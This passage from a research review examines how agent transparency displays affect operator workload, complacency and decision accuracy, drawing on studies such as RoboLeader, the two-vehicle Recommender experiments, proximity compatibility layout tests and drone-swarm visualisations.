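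Displaying uncertainty seems to have had another drawback, which the workload ratings did not capture. In the 2016 paper by Stowers and colleagues, participants performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface when it displayed uncertainty, but they appeared to find it less usable. Mercado and colleagues found no drop in usability. Usability ratings are a poor guide to whether a display improves decisions, but people who dislike a display may stop consulting it after the experiment.

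### Extra detail and uncritical acceptance

People made better decisions in the base-defence task, which shows that they used the extra information. In two experiments with a convoy of three vehicles, more information sometimes had the opposite effect. Wright's dissertation, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (2016), describes both experiments, as does *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), a report by Wright, Chen and colleagues for the Army Research Laboratory. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, and participants decided whether to accept them while also watching for threats and answering messages from their commander.

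Wright assigned each participant to one of three displays, which differed by only a few words. The first showed only the recommendation to change the convoy's path. The second added the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third also showed when the agent had received the report, such as one hour ago.

In the first experiment, icons on the map showed possible events along the current route but not along the alternative. People who saw the agent's reasons accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw none. People who also saw the time of the report accepted significantly more wrong recommendations than those who saw reasons alone, and did not do significantly better than those who saw no reasons.

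An old report is less reliable than a new one, but a participant who learns that a report of fog is an hour old still has to decide whether the fog has lifted, and the display did not show how the agent had accounted for the delay. Wright considers the report time ambiguous and concludes that it encouraged complacency, by which she means uncritical acceptance of the agent's advice. The uncertainty message in the base-defence task was more specific, because it named the factor in doubt and what it might affect. This may be why it led people to check the agent's advice while the report time led them to accept it, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

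Showing RoboLeader's reasons did not increase response times or workload in the first experiment, and participants with access to them seem to have spotted threats better, so there is no sign that the reasons took attention away from other tasks. However, participants rated RoboLeader as less usable when it gave its reasons than with either of the other displays. They also tended to trust it least, which is reasonable given that they caught more of its mistakes.

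In the second experiment, the map showed events along both routes. The agent's reasons now had little effect on how often people accepted wrong advice, presumably because they could compare the routes themselves. Overall workload again did not rise, and people reported less mental demand and more satisfaction with their own performance. The ambiguous detail still appeared to encourage complacency, as people made poorer decisions and made them faster. In the second base-defence experiment, by contrast, decisions were slower but better. Response time is therefore hard to interpret on its own, since a quick decision may mean that the display has saved the operator work or that the operator has stopped weighing the evidence.

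In a comparison of the two experiments, people with information on both routes rejected the agent's advice more often, whichever version of its messages they saw. This is an improvement only when the advice is wrong. Among people who saw the reasons without the report time, however, the extra map information made no difference to complacency, trust or situation awareness. Wright and colleagues conclude that more information about the surroundings may offset some of the harm from a badly chosen level of transparency.

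### Looking at the evidence before the recommendation

In the mission-planning experiment from *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars who had to decide whether to land a probe. An AI proposed a trajectory, with six charts of properties such as speed, heating and acceleration. Participants made their own decision, learned whether the AI advised them to land or abort, and then made a final choice.

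Beforehand, two groups of participants examined the conditions the AI took into account: the positions of navigation satellites, dust storms near the landing site and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. One group only looked at this information, while the other also answered a question about each item. A control group skipped this stage. The experimenters ran the study twice with 90 people each time, first with an AI that was always right and then with one that was right in 60% of scenarios.

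With the unreliable AI, people who had examined the conditions reported more effort and mental demand. They also agreed with the AI's wrong advice less often, and their agreement fell towards 40% as they became more involved with the conditions (p = .0006). In the first run, the extra effort came with lower frustration, but in the second run there was no significant drop in frustration.

The added information raised workload here but was still worth having, because it gave participants a way to recognise the AI's errors, which occurred in particular weather conditions that the control group never saw. Unlike a forecast, which does a calculation for the operator, it had participants take on a stage of the work that the control group left entirely to the AI, and nothing offset the extra looking and thinking.

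The paper presents its technique as showing people the evidence before the AI's recommendation. Every group, including the control group, made a decision before learning the recommendation, so the comparison supports giving people the evidence but does not test whether they need to see it first.

In another part of the experiment, half of the participants had to mark each trajectory chart as good, bad or maybe, while the others only looked at them. Marking the charts tended to make the task more demanding and frustrating, and it did not significantly improve people's agreement with the AI in either run. This suggests that working harder on the same evidence does not reliably help, although people did benefit from new evidence about when the AI might be wrong.

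### Several agents at once

The base-defence operator supervises several vehicles but takes advice from only one agent. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of working with two agents at Tsinghua University, in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*. One agent recommended unmanned vehicles for a mission. The other kept a ship on course, and the operator had to choose one of five responses, from "OK" to a full takeover, depending on how many of its readings were abnormal.

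In the first experiment, 12 undergraduates either worked with one agent at a time or monitored two at once. The total number of tasks was the same, so any difference came from doing them together. The average NASA-TLX workload score rose from 39.8 with one agent to 48.3 with two. Participants also felt less aware of the situation and less able to follow what the agents were doing. The awareness ratings partly overlap with workload, though, because the awareness questionnaire asks how much attention the situation demands.

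Working with two different types of agent instead of two of the same type raised the score by 2.7 points, a significant difference. In the second experiment, with 22 undergraduates, the difference was 2.6 points but was not significant. The two estimates are close, so switching between types of agent seems likely to raise the score slightly, though the samples are too small to establish this firmly.

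The second experiment also varied transparency. With the simpler display, the vehicle agent showed only its ranking, and the ship agent flagged abnormal values. With the fuller display, the vehicle agent also showed how it calculated its scores, and the ship agent analysed the readings to help with the diagnosis. Average workload fell from 42.1 to 36.4 with the fuller display, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%.

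This experiment comes closer to measuring offloading than any of the base-defence experiments. Participants had the formulas for the vehicle scores with both displays, so the fuller display mainly saved them the calculation. But Xu and colleagues changed both agents' displays together, so their results do not separate the effect of saving that calculation from the effect of the help with diagnosing the ship. They also did not vary the number of agents, so it remains unclear whether a more transparent display could offset the extra workload of a second agent.

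## Choosing between two vehicles when the aid does the arithmetic

Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia study a narrower decision than how to defend a base. Their participants choose between two unmanned vehicles with advice from the Recommender. This involves searching a map, adding and comparing, so it is fairly clear which steps a fuller display removes. Most participants were students who learned the task and then did 120 to 200 missions in one session of 2 to 2.5 hours.

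### One mission, step by step

In the invented mission below, lower scores are better, and each weight goes entirely to the vehicle with the better score, however small its lead.

| | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 2 after rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 40 | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| Discoverability | 40 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Fuel use | 20 | 10 | 13 | 13 |

Vehicle 2 is better at first on time and discoverability, so it leads 80 to 20. Rain on its route then adds 4 to its travel time, so the 40 points for time go to vehicle 1, which now leads 60 to 40.

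In the experiments, rain would be one of four symbols on the map, each with a letter for the score it changes and the amount to add or subtract. Only the high-transparency graph gives the adjusted scores. An operator who works out the mission has to take these steps:

| Step | Adjusted scores not on screen | Adjusted scores on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Find what changes the scores | Search the map and see which symbols lie on a route | Not needed to reach an answer |
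| Interpret it | Rain, vehicle 2, time, plus 4 | Not needed to reach an answer |
| Adjust the score | Add 4 to 10 and remember 14 | Read 14 |
| Compare the vehicles | 12 with 14, 9 with 8, 10 with 13 | Look for the green borders |
| Add the weights | 40 + 20 for vehicle 1, 40 for vehicle 2 | The same |
| Check that the aid has missed nothing | Already done during the search | Search the map and match the symbols on the routes with those above the bars |

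If the Recommender fails to account for the rain, the bar for vehicle 2's travel time stays at 10 with no symbol above it, and vehicle 2 gets the green border and appears as Plan A. The graph matches the advice, so the mistake is visible only on the map. An operator who relies on the graph avoids the searching and adding but sends the wrong vehicle. The operator therefore still has to check the map, even though the display does the calculation. With low transparency, an operator who works out the mission sees the rain in the process.

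An operator who finds a mistake still has to work out whether it changes the advice. If the Recommender adds 1 for the rain instead of 4, vehicle 2's time becomes 11, which beats the other vehicle's 12, and the advice is wrong. If it adds 3, the time becomes 13 and the advice is right despite the error. Tatasciore and colleagues put harmless errors like this into a tenth of the missions with correct advice, so that participants could not just reject the advice whenever they saw an error. When the aid makes a mistake, the operator therefore has to do some of the arithmetic, correcting the score and comparing the vehicles again.

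### Checking a total

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared high transparency with a medium version that already included the adjusted scores. In the example, the medium display would show 14, while the high display would also show the original 10, the rain symbol and the added 4. Because both displays did the addition, the saving must have another source.

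Checking is the most likely source. An operator who sees only the total, 14, has to redo the sum to verify it, but one with the fuller display only has to match its symbol and its 4 with those on the map. The 193 participants had reason to check, because on every mission they had to report whether the Recommender's information was accurate. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* counts a hit only if the participant both accepted a correct plan and judged the information correctly.

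With high transparency, people's correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 18.0 seconds with medium transparency. Their NASA-TLX workload score was lower (53.0 versus 57.6) and their hit rate was higher (94% versus 88%), but they did not reject wrong plans more often. Both displays used bar graphs, so the comparison does not test the experimenters' view that graphics work better than text.

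The Recommender was reliable on 65% of missions for half of the participants and on 90% for the other half. At medium transparency, people had fewer hits with the less reliable aid, but at high transparency reliability made no significant difference to hits. Seeing how the aid reached each score apparently helped people recognise good information from an aid that was often wrong. However, at high transparency, people with the more reliable aid rejected only 65% of wrong plans, compared with 76% for people with the less reliable one. The experimenters suspect that people checked the reliable aid less closely, though they could not rule out that people had looked at the information and misunderstood it. The more reliable aid gave at most 12 wrong plans in 120 missions, so each person's rejection rate is based on very few decisions.

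In all of these comparisons, the display came with a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* by having each of 142 students do 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. They gave the students no additional information, a medium amount or a high amount.

| Additional information | Workload, 0 to 100 | Time for a correct decision |
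|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 14.2 seconds |
| Medium | 59.3 | 19.9 seconds |
| High | 52.9 | 15.7 seconds |

Medium information made the task slower and more demanding than high information. The group without additional information may have had low scores partly because it had less to do. After each mission, the other two groups had three seconds to report whether the information was accurate, while this group waited for a countdown to finish. Some of the eight-point difference between no information and medium information may therefore come from having to check the information's accuracy.

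The medium and high groups had the same duty, so the comparison between them is fairer. They judged the accuracy of the information about equally well and were right on more than 90% of missions. Someone who always answered "accurate" would have been right on only about two thirds. The high group's lower workload therefore seems more likely to come from the fuller display making checking easier than from careless checking.

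Recommendations made participants more accurate (89% versus 85%) and about 1.3 seconds faster, but did not change their workload. If people had accepted the advice instead of working out the mission, their workload would probably have fallen. They were slightly better at judging the information without a recommendation (94% versus 93%). Gegoff and colleagues interpret this as a sign of closer scrutiny, but a difference of one percentage point is weak evidence for that.

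They also report that additional information improved the choice of vehicle only when it came with a recommendation. This result comes from planned comparisons within each condition. The benefit did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = .28), so it is uncertain whether the information helps more with a recommendation. The results do not support their prediction that it would help more without one.

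### Practice, deadlines and attention

Operators save effort only once they can read the bars quickly. In their second experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 88 students three blocks of 50 missions in varying order: one with low transparency, one with high transparency and one in which the students could choose. In the first block, students with high transparency were neither faster nor more accurate than those with low transparency. In the last block, students with high transparency were faster, accepted more correct plans and were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. These comparisons are between different people, about 29 per group, so they are less certain than the comparisons within the same person, but they suggest that, at first, learning to use the display takes up some of the effort it saves.

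In the first experiment, with 73 participants, people's ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice did not improve overall. Tatasciore and colleagues think that mixing low and high transparency within one block may have kept people from developing a routine for reading the fuller display. Participants also had six seconds to study the weights and the map before the advice appeared, which may have reduced the benefit of seeing the same factors in the graph.

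Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. High transparency improved their accuracy but did not protect them against the effects of the shorter deadline, even though having less to calculate should help an operator cope with one.

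High transparency may save too little time. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which also allowed 25 seconds, correct decisions took an average of 11.7 seconds with low transparency and 10.7 with high. A 12-second limit leaves little time to spare with either display. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by their group in which higher transparency also did not offset the effects of a second task that the aid could not help with. The squad-robot studies did not test this kind of pressure. Here, the fuller display remained useful but did not free enough capacity to make up for the added demands.

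People also differ in how well they can use the extra information. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compared no, medium and high transparency among people who differed in attention control, the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions. Transparency helped people with higher attention control use the advice more accurately, but those with lower attention control did not benefit.

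This fits the steps in the example, because an operator who sees three bar graphs, several symbols and a table still has to pick out the part that matters. An average improvement in accuracy can therefore hide a group whose accuracy the display doesn't improve. The result covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the same people also find the display more tiring. The finding may also not be fully independent of the study by Gegoff and colleagues. They used the same three amounts of information and measured their participants' attention control without reporting the results, so the two papers may share participants.

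### Opening the fuller display on request

Letting operators decide when to see the extra information might solve the problem, since they could skip it whenever the display would save them little. Tatasciore and colleagues also expected people who asked for information to read it more carefully and catch more mistakes.

In the first experiment, participants looked at the mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose low or high transparency. They chose high transparency on 39% of missions. In the second, they started each mission with low transparency and could click a button at any time to add the remaining information. They did so on 43% of missions. The fuller display appeared without delay and caused no significant clutter.

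Participants varied widely around these averages. In the first experiment, 12 of the 73 participants never opened the fuller display and four opened it every time. In the second, 21 of the 88 never opened it and 12 always did. Participants in the first experiment rated the missions on which they opened it as harder than the others, with an average difficulty of 5.5 out of 10 compared with 3.9. People chose the fuller display on 37% of low-risk missions and 40% of high-risk missions, which was not a significant difference, even though choosing the wrong vehicle on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus.

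Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people avoided the display because it gave them more to process. If so, people expected that reading it would take more effort than it saved on most missions. That expectation is reasonable for easy missions, where a single score decides the choice and the graph replaces at most an addition or two. The graph replaces much more when two scores count equally and several symbols lie on the routes. So it is unclear whether people opened the display too rarely. Tatasciore and colleagues also hesitate to conclude that they did, because people opened it on harder missions, where they would probably have made more mistakes anyway.

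Letting people choose the transparency level did not make them more accurate than a fixed low or high display in either experiment. In the first experiment, it also raised their workload scores. The block with a choice had only 50 missions, compared with 100 in the fixed block, so its length can't explain the increase. The extra click can't explain it either, because participants in the fixed block also had to confirm the transparency level before each mission. The most plausible cause is the effort of deciding which level to use.

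In the second experiment, workload did not differ significantly between low, high and self-selected transparency, although the result was at the usual threshold (p = .050). Tatasciore and colleagues think the switch to a rating after every mission may explain why the result changed. People in the first experiment also had to choose a display before every mission, while those in the second could do nothing and keep the simpler one. An optional button may therefore be less demanding than a compulsory question, but nobody has compared the two directly.

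*Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) reported more favourable results in another task with several unmanned vehicles. One group could request parts of the agent's explanation as needed, and another had to go through it in a fixed order. The group that could choose trusted the agent more and performed at least as well. Its members opened the fuller information on 68% of trials, according to Tatasciore and colleagues.

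Some details come from an early report by Vered's team in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of workshop papers. The agent proposed two plans for watching over a set of assets on land and at sea, and the 36 students had to choose one or reject both. Tabs on the screen showed the facts the agent had used, its inferences and its predictions. Students who could open the tabs as they liked responded about 15% faster than those who had to follow a fixed order. They were right on 55% of decisions, compared with 51% in the other group, but this difference was not significant.

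The early report claims that information on demand reduced workload, but its published results cover only accuracy, response time, usability and trust. Faster responses are weak evidence of lower workload, since people can work harder for a shorter time. The comparison also favours information on demand, because the alternative required people to open every page. In the two-vehicle task, the fixed high display showed everything at once, and people could ignore what they did not need. The two studies are compatible, because choosing what to read may be better than going through everything in order but no better than seeing it all on one screen.

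The difference in how often people opened the information may simply reflect how hard the tasks were. The students in Vered's experiment were wrong on almost half of their decisions, so their task seems to have been much harder than choosing between two vehicles. Since people in the two-vehicle task opened the fuller display more often when they expected a mission to be difficult, one would expect people to use it more in a harder task.

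### Saved arithmetic or less checking

The pooled analysis by Tatasciore and colleagues combines six experiments and uses five of them to analyze workload. With high transparency, workload was lower and people accepted correct plans more often, but they did not reject wrong plans more often, and they became more inclined to agree with the Recommender. Workload may therefore have fallen because people had less to calculate or because they checked the advice less.

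In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students did 100 missions with each display and rated their workload from 1 to 10 after every mission. The advice was right on 75% of missions.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong plans rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Workload, 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

A summary table in the paper reverses the two acceptance rates, but the paper's detailed figures and text match the direction given here.

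Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such decisions, separates how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice from how readily they agree. The measures are called sensitivity (d′) and bias (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct plans a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong plans they accept. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling correct plans from wrong ones, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to agree. The average rates in the table give a d′ of about 1.7 with low transparency and 2.0 with high, while c moves from about −0.25 to −0.36. The published values, which are averages across individuals, differ slightly but show the same pattern.

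High transparency helped people tell correct plans from wrong ones, but it also made them more willing to agree, so the benefit appeared almost entirely in the correct plans they accepted. They accepted 91% of correct plans, while their rejection rate for wrong plans barely moved, from 72% to 73%. Greater willingness to agree cannot explain the whole result, because on its own it would have lowered the rejection rate to about 63%. If discrimination had improved by the same amount without any change in bias, the rejection rate would have risen to about 77%.

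This tendency to agree may be reasonable. When three quarters of the advice is right and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best strategy under the same theory is to agree even more readily than these participants did with either display. With low transparency, they behaved as if accepting a wrong plan were about twice as bad as refusing a correct one, and with high transparency, about one and a half times as bad. This shift is harmless or even helpful if the two errors are equally bad, but it is in the wrong direction if accepting a wrong plan could destroy a vehicle and refusing a correct one only causes a delay.

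The same experiment also suggests that people's workload can fall when they trust the advice more. For 67 of the participants, the Recommender labelled its advice as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% and 60% confidence. Although the labels did none of the arithmetic for them, these participants rated their workload 0.29 points lower on high-confidence missions than on the others. They also decided 1.7 seconds faster, but rejected only 64% of wrong plans instead of 74%. The fuller display used for high transparency lowered the same people's workload by a similar amount, 0.31 points.

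The missions with lower confidence labels also included more wrong advice, which weakens this comparison because the wrong advice may itself have made them harder. The label affected workload more when people had the fuller display, possibly because they mainly used the graph to check lower-confidence advice, but nobody recorded where they looked.

The participants had also done 20 practice missions without the Recommender. They chose the right vehicle on about 83% of these and rated their workload at around 4.2, about the same as with the Recommender and high transparency. The bars therefore may not have saved much of the effort of doing the task by hand. However, the participants did the practice missions first, when they were fresh and had no advice to evaluate, and the experimenters did not test the difference.

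In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) directly recorded how often participants used a calculator to verify the advice. Participants lost some money each time they used it. For high-risk decisions, they used it more, rejected more wrong advice and reported higher workload. Checking took effort and probably helped them catch mistakes.

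With higher transparency, people used the calculator less, but their decisions were no more accurate and their workload did not change. The fuller display also removed the extra time that people otherwise took over high-risk decisions. It seems more likely that people replaced the calculator with the information on the display than that they stopped checking, which should have lowered both their workload and their accuracy. The display gave them part of the same answer but still took effort to read. Loft and colleagues regard the reduced use of the calculator as a benefit. That is fair as long as the display is correct, but the display can repeat the aid's mistakes, and people who use the calculator less lose an independent check on them.

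The lower workload therefore probably has both causes, in proportions that depend on the task. When participants had to report whether the information was accurate, high transparency reduced their workload compared with medium transparency without making them worse at spotting errors, which is good evidence that the display saved them effort. When they only had to accept or refuse the plan, their workload also fell, but they agreed more often and were no better at rejecting wrong plans, so some of the reduction may have come from checking less.

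Tatasciore et al. and Gegoff et al. both recommend eye tracking or displays that hide information until the participant uncovers it. The second method could separate the two possible causes of the lower workload ratings. In one block, the experimenter would cover the map symbols and count how many each participant uncovered before deciding. In another, participants would have to uncover every symbol on a route before answering. If high transparency still lowered their workload in that block, the reduction could not come from skipping the search. If the difference disappeared, the lower ratings in the earlier experiments would mostly reflect people looking at the map less.

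## Grouping information on the screen: layout tests and robot swarms

With the Recommender's graph, the operator doesn't have to do the arithmetic but still has to compare the graph with symbols on a map in another panel. A designer could try to reduce that effort by rearranging the display without changing the information on it. The proximity compatibility principle (Wickens and Carswell, 1995) predicts that placing information close together helps when it serves the same task or mental operation.

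### What the principle predicts

According to Andre and Wickens (1989), in *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display*, two values can be close because they are near each other on the screen, share a colour, have the same format (two numbers rather than a number and a bar), or are features of one object. For example, an aircraft's attitude indicator shows both pitch and bank with a single moving horizon, since pilots often need the two together.

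The principle also predicts that grouping will hinder tasks that require only one value, because the operator has to ignore the others, which is easier when they are separate. Grouping the same data should therefore help with some questions and hinder others.

Take two aircraft that each have fuel for 60 minutes:

| | Flight out | Search | Flight back | Total | Fuel to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
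| Aircraft A | 10 | 15 | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Aircraft B | 20 | 13 | 20 | 53 | 7 |

A display with separate windows might give the operator the fuel limit and the first three columns as numbers. To find out which aircraft has more fuel to spare, the operator has to check several windows, keep a running total for each aircraft and subtract it from 60. An integrated display could instead show the same values as one bar per aircraft, with the three times drawn end to end and a line at 60 minutes.

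The bars should save effort because the operator can look in one place and has no running total to remember. The gap between the end of the bar and the line shows the spare fuel, so the operator can see that aircraft B has little to spare without calculating anything.

The windows are better for judging which aircraft will search for longer, because the operator only has to compare 15 with 13. In the bars, A's search runs from minute 10 to minute 25 and B's from minute 20 to minute 33. The two segments start at different points, so a difference of two minutes is hard to see. The designer could print the numbers inside the segments, but that would bring back some of the reading that the bars had removed.

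Andre and Wickens state the principle in terms of performance. Most of the layout experiments did not test whether following it also lowers reported workload, though this is reasonable to assume because the operator has less to search for and remember.

### Experiments that changed the layout

Andre and Wickens tested position and colour in three experiments with a simulated light aircraft. In the first, participants looked at five dials for 1.5 seconds. Three showed airspeed, bank and flap setting, which together determined how likely the aircraft was to stall, and the other two were clutter. After the dials disappeared, a word on the screen indicated whether to estimate the probability of a stall or recall a single value. The experimenters varied the distance between the relevant dials and whether colour set them apart. In later experiments they gave the relevant dials a common colour and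 removed the clutter.

Colour had the effects that the principle predicts, but distance did not. Performance on both tasks seemed to depend mainly on how close the relevant dials were to irrelevant ones. This matters for agent displays because moving the agent's information onto the operator's map brings it closer to the few symbols the operator needs, but also to everything else on the map. The operator no longer has to look at another panel but may take longer to find the right symbol.

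Earlier work had also given little support to placing related information close together. Andre and Wickens describe an experiment by Barnett and Wickens (1988) in which people combined four cues to decide whether to abort a simulated flight mission. Putting the cues in the centre of the screen instead of in four separate places did not significantly help. In another experiment, by Harwood and colleagues (1986), participants allocated resources to two imaginary teams on a treasure hunt. Grouping the teams' attributes by position or by colour reduced reaction time equally, and using both reduced it no further. Colour may therefore be a practical substitute for position, since a computer display can recolour an airspeed dial to match whichever instruments matter at the time, even though the dial cannot sit next to all the instruments a pilot might need to combine it with.

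*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* is closer to the question of agent displays and also covers workload. In the experiment, eleven qualified pilots kept an aircraft on track, monitored its systems and acquired targets in a flight simulation. In some conditions an automated system took over the targeting, and the targeting display moved near the systems-monitoring display, far from it, or to a neutral position. The experimenters expected the near position to improve performance and lower workload, because monitoring an automated targeting task resembles monitoring the aircraft's systems.

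Automation helped the pilots, but the results did not confirm the expected benefit of location. The experimenters still see an advantage for grouping, because only the near position improved both performance and workload. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If the near position had lowered workload by 8 points and the far position by 6, each with a margin of error of 7 points, only the first reduction would be significant, even though the positions barely differed. Showing that location matters requires comparing the positions directly, and with eleven pilots that comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

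The experiment may also be a poor test of the principle, because two tasks can be similar without requiring the operator to combine their information. For example, a pilot who checks a fuel gauge and then a target does not combine the two, so placing them together would mainly shorten the eye movement between them.

*Applying the proximity compatibility and the control-display compatibility principles to engineering design* (2006) tested a task in which people had to weigh values against each other to find designs that met several objectives at once. Participants used either a separable interface, which kept the values apart, or a configural one, which arranged them into a pattern. The results suggest that the proximity compatibility principle is a good indicator of task performance. A second principle, that controls should be easy to tell apart by their arrangement and how they operate,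 was an indicator of efficiency. These findings support grouping for tasks with trade-offs, but they concern performance and efficiency rather than workload, and the participants were not supervising an agent.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compared operators' workload when the same agent information was shown in integrated and in separate form. The closest comparisons also change something else. For instance, the nuclear simulator studies in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* changed both the kind of automation and the kind of display. The claim that integration offsets the workload of transparency is therefore an inference from display research, not an established result.

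The two-vehicle task would suit a direct test. The Recommender's adjusted scores could appear beside each vehicle on the map or in a separate panel, either as merged bars or as a list of the original scores and corrections, making four displays with the same content. Participants would choose a vehicle on most missions and report a single score on the others, so the experimenter could measure both the benefits and the drawbacks of merging. Workload ratings after each mission would show whether position or form matters more, and the capacity coefficient that Fallon and colleagues demonstrated could measure processing efficiency.

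### One symbol for two hundred robots

When an agent consists of hundreds of robots, the designer almost has to merge information. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) compared a display that showed every robot with one that showed a single symbol for each group. The operator supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones that searched a city for the best site within 500 metres of their base. Each group worked much like bees choosing a new hive. Scouts assessed the sites and returned to recruit others, and once half the group favoured a site, the whole group moved there and started again. The operator could send more drones to investigate a site, tell a group to abandon it, or order the group to move there once 30% of its drones supported the site.

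The individual display showed all 800 drones as moving marks, coloured by what each was doing. The group display replaced them with four rectangles. Each rectangle had four sections, one each for drones that were undecided, favouring a site, committed to a site or moving. A section grew brighter as more drones entered that state. Each site also had a green half for its value and a blue half for its support. On both displays, the operator could open pop-up windows with the exact numbers.

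Roundtree and colleagues expected the group display to increase situation awareness and lower workload. Once a minute, they asked the operators questions such as which groups were investigating site 3 or whether support for site 1 would fall. A later analysis, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), added results from a simpler algorithm. With that algorithm, the drones still searched, but the operator had to build support for a site and make the final choice. The first two columns of figures below appear in both papers, so the second paper extends the first and is not an independent replication.

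| | Drones decide, individual display | Drones decide, group display | Operator decides, individual display | Operator decides, group display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% | 68% | 87% |
| Overall workload, 0 to 100 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 50.6 |
| Mental demand | 19.3 | 23.6 | 18.3 | 16.5 |
| Physical demand | 1.7 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Temporal demand | 11.8 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
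| Performance | 10.7 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| Effort | 11.4 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Frustration | 7.4 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Screen covered 15 seconds before a question | 30.2% | 31.4% | 31.3% | 31.8% |

The improvement in awareness was large and significant with both algorithms, on questions about what was happening, what it meant and what would happen soon. The effect on workload is less clear. In the first paper, Roundtree and colleagues count their hypothesis as supported partly because overall workload was lower with the group display, but they report that the difference was not significant. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 13 points lower with the group display to 3 points higher.

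The difference between the displays also varies in direction across the six scales. Each figure in the table is a scale's weighted contribution to the total. When the drones made their own decisions, mental demand contributed significantly more with the group display, and performance contributed significantly less. Roundtree and colleagues interpret the lower performance score to mean that people thought they had done less well. But on the standard NASA-TLX, a high performance rating means poor performance and adds to workload. If the experimenters used that scale, people with the group display thought they had done better, which fits their answers to the awareness questions.

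The performance contribution was 5.6 points lower with the group display, which is more than the entire 5.1-point difference in overall workload. Most of the apparent reduction in workload may therefore reflect people's satisfaction with their results rather than an easier task.

The higher mental demand is uncertain for a similar reason. A rating of 70 contributes 18.7 points if the person gives mental demand a weight of 4, and 23.3 points with a weight of 5. That gap is about as large as the difference between the displays. People who worried less about their performance may have chosen mental demand more often when they compared the scales, without rating it higher. Participants also rated how much attention the task demanded in a separate questionnaire on situation awareness, and the averages were almost identical, at 5.0 out of 7 with the individual display and 5.1 with the group display.

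### Clutter and the pop-up windows

The group display removed 800 moving marks, but slightly more of the screen was covered when people used it. The difference was significant when the drones made their own decisions. It came from the pop-up windows, which people kept open for longer with the group display. All 800 drones covered about 2.5% of the screen and a single window with information about a site covered 1.6%, so two open windows took up more space than the swarm.

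People kept the site windows open because 13 of the 24 awareness questions relied on information in them, and the blue half of a site symbol did not show which group supported the site or by exactly how much. With the group display, awareness answers tended to be slightly better when more of the screen had been covered shortly before the question, presumably because the window with the answer was already open. Covered area is also a crude measure of clutter. By this measure, a still window adds more clutter than hundreds of small moving objects, although the moving objects may be harder to ignore. The experimenters also did not know the size of the screen used for the group display, so they calculated its clutter with the dimensions of the other screen.

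### Why the second analysis did not support the hypothesis

In the second analysis, Roundtree and colleagues predicted that the group display would work best with the algorithm that let the drones decide. They concluded that the results did not support this, because the best combination depended on what they measured. With the group display, people answered 90% of questions about the future correctly when the drones decided, compared with 77% when the operator decided. But the average workload score was lower when the operator decided, and the contribution of mental demand was significantly lower (16.5 compared with 23.6).

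People found the task less demanding when they had more to do. Roundtree and colleagues suggest this was because operators who made the decisions could control the pace. When the drones decided, the operator had to follow four groups whose choices kept changing and intervene before a group moved to a poor site. The group display may have made this harder because it made changes in the swarm less visible, so people had to open windows to work out what was happening.

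Practice could also explain the lower mental demand in the final trial. Every participant's final trial used the algorithm that required the operator to decide, and by then they had practised with the commands and symbols in at least one earlier trial. That practice would be expected to reduce mental demand even if the algorithms were equally demanding.

The group display was also not easier in every respect. When the operator decided, frustration was higher with the group display (7.1 versus 3.8), the only significant difference in frustration between the displays. Roundtree and colleagues write that the group display caused less frustration, which matches the averages when the drones decided, but that difference was not significant. An operator who has to steer a group may find it useful to see individual drones respond to a command, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

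A more basic weakness of the display comparison is that the experimenters did not assign people to displays at random. The 28 people with the individual display were at Oregon State University, and the 28 with the group display were at Vanderbilt University. The Vanderbilt participants also used a third algorithm, so they had more practice by the final trial. These factors probably can't fully explain a difference as large as 25 percentage points in awareness, but they could easily produce a five-point difference in workload.

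The two displays also contained different information. The group symbol combined the states of 200 drones and left out their positions, so the experiment tested combining information and removing it together. Whether the positions matter depends on the task. In an earlier experiment that Roundtree and colleagues describe, people predicted where a swarm would go most accurately when they saw every robot or an ellipse around the swarm's centre, and less accurately when they saw only selected leaders. The ellipse apparently preserved what people needed for the prediction with far fewer marks on the screen.

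### How much detail to remove

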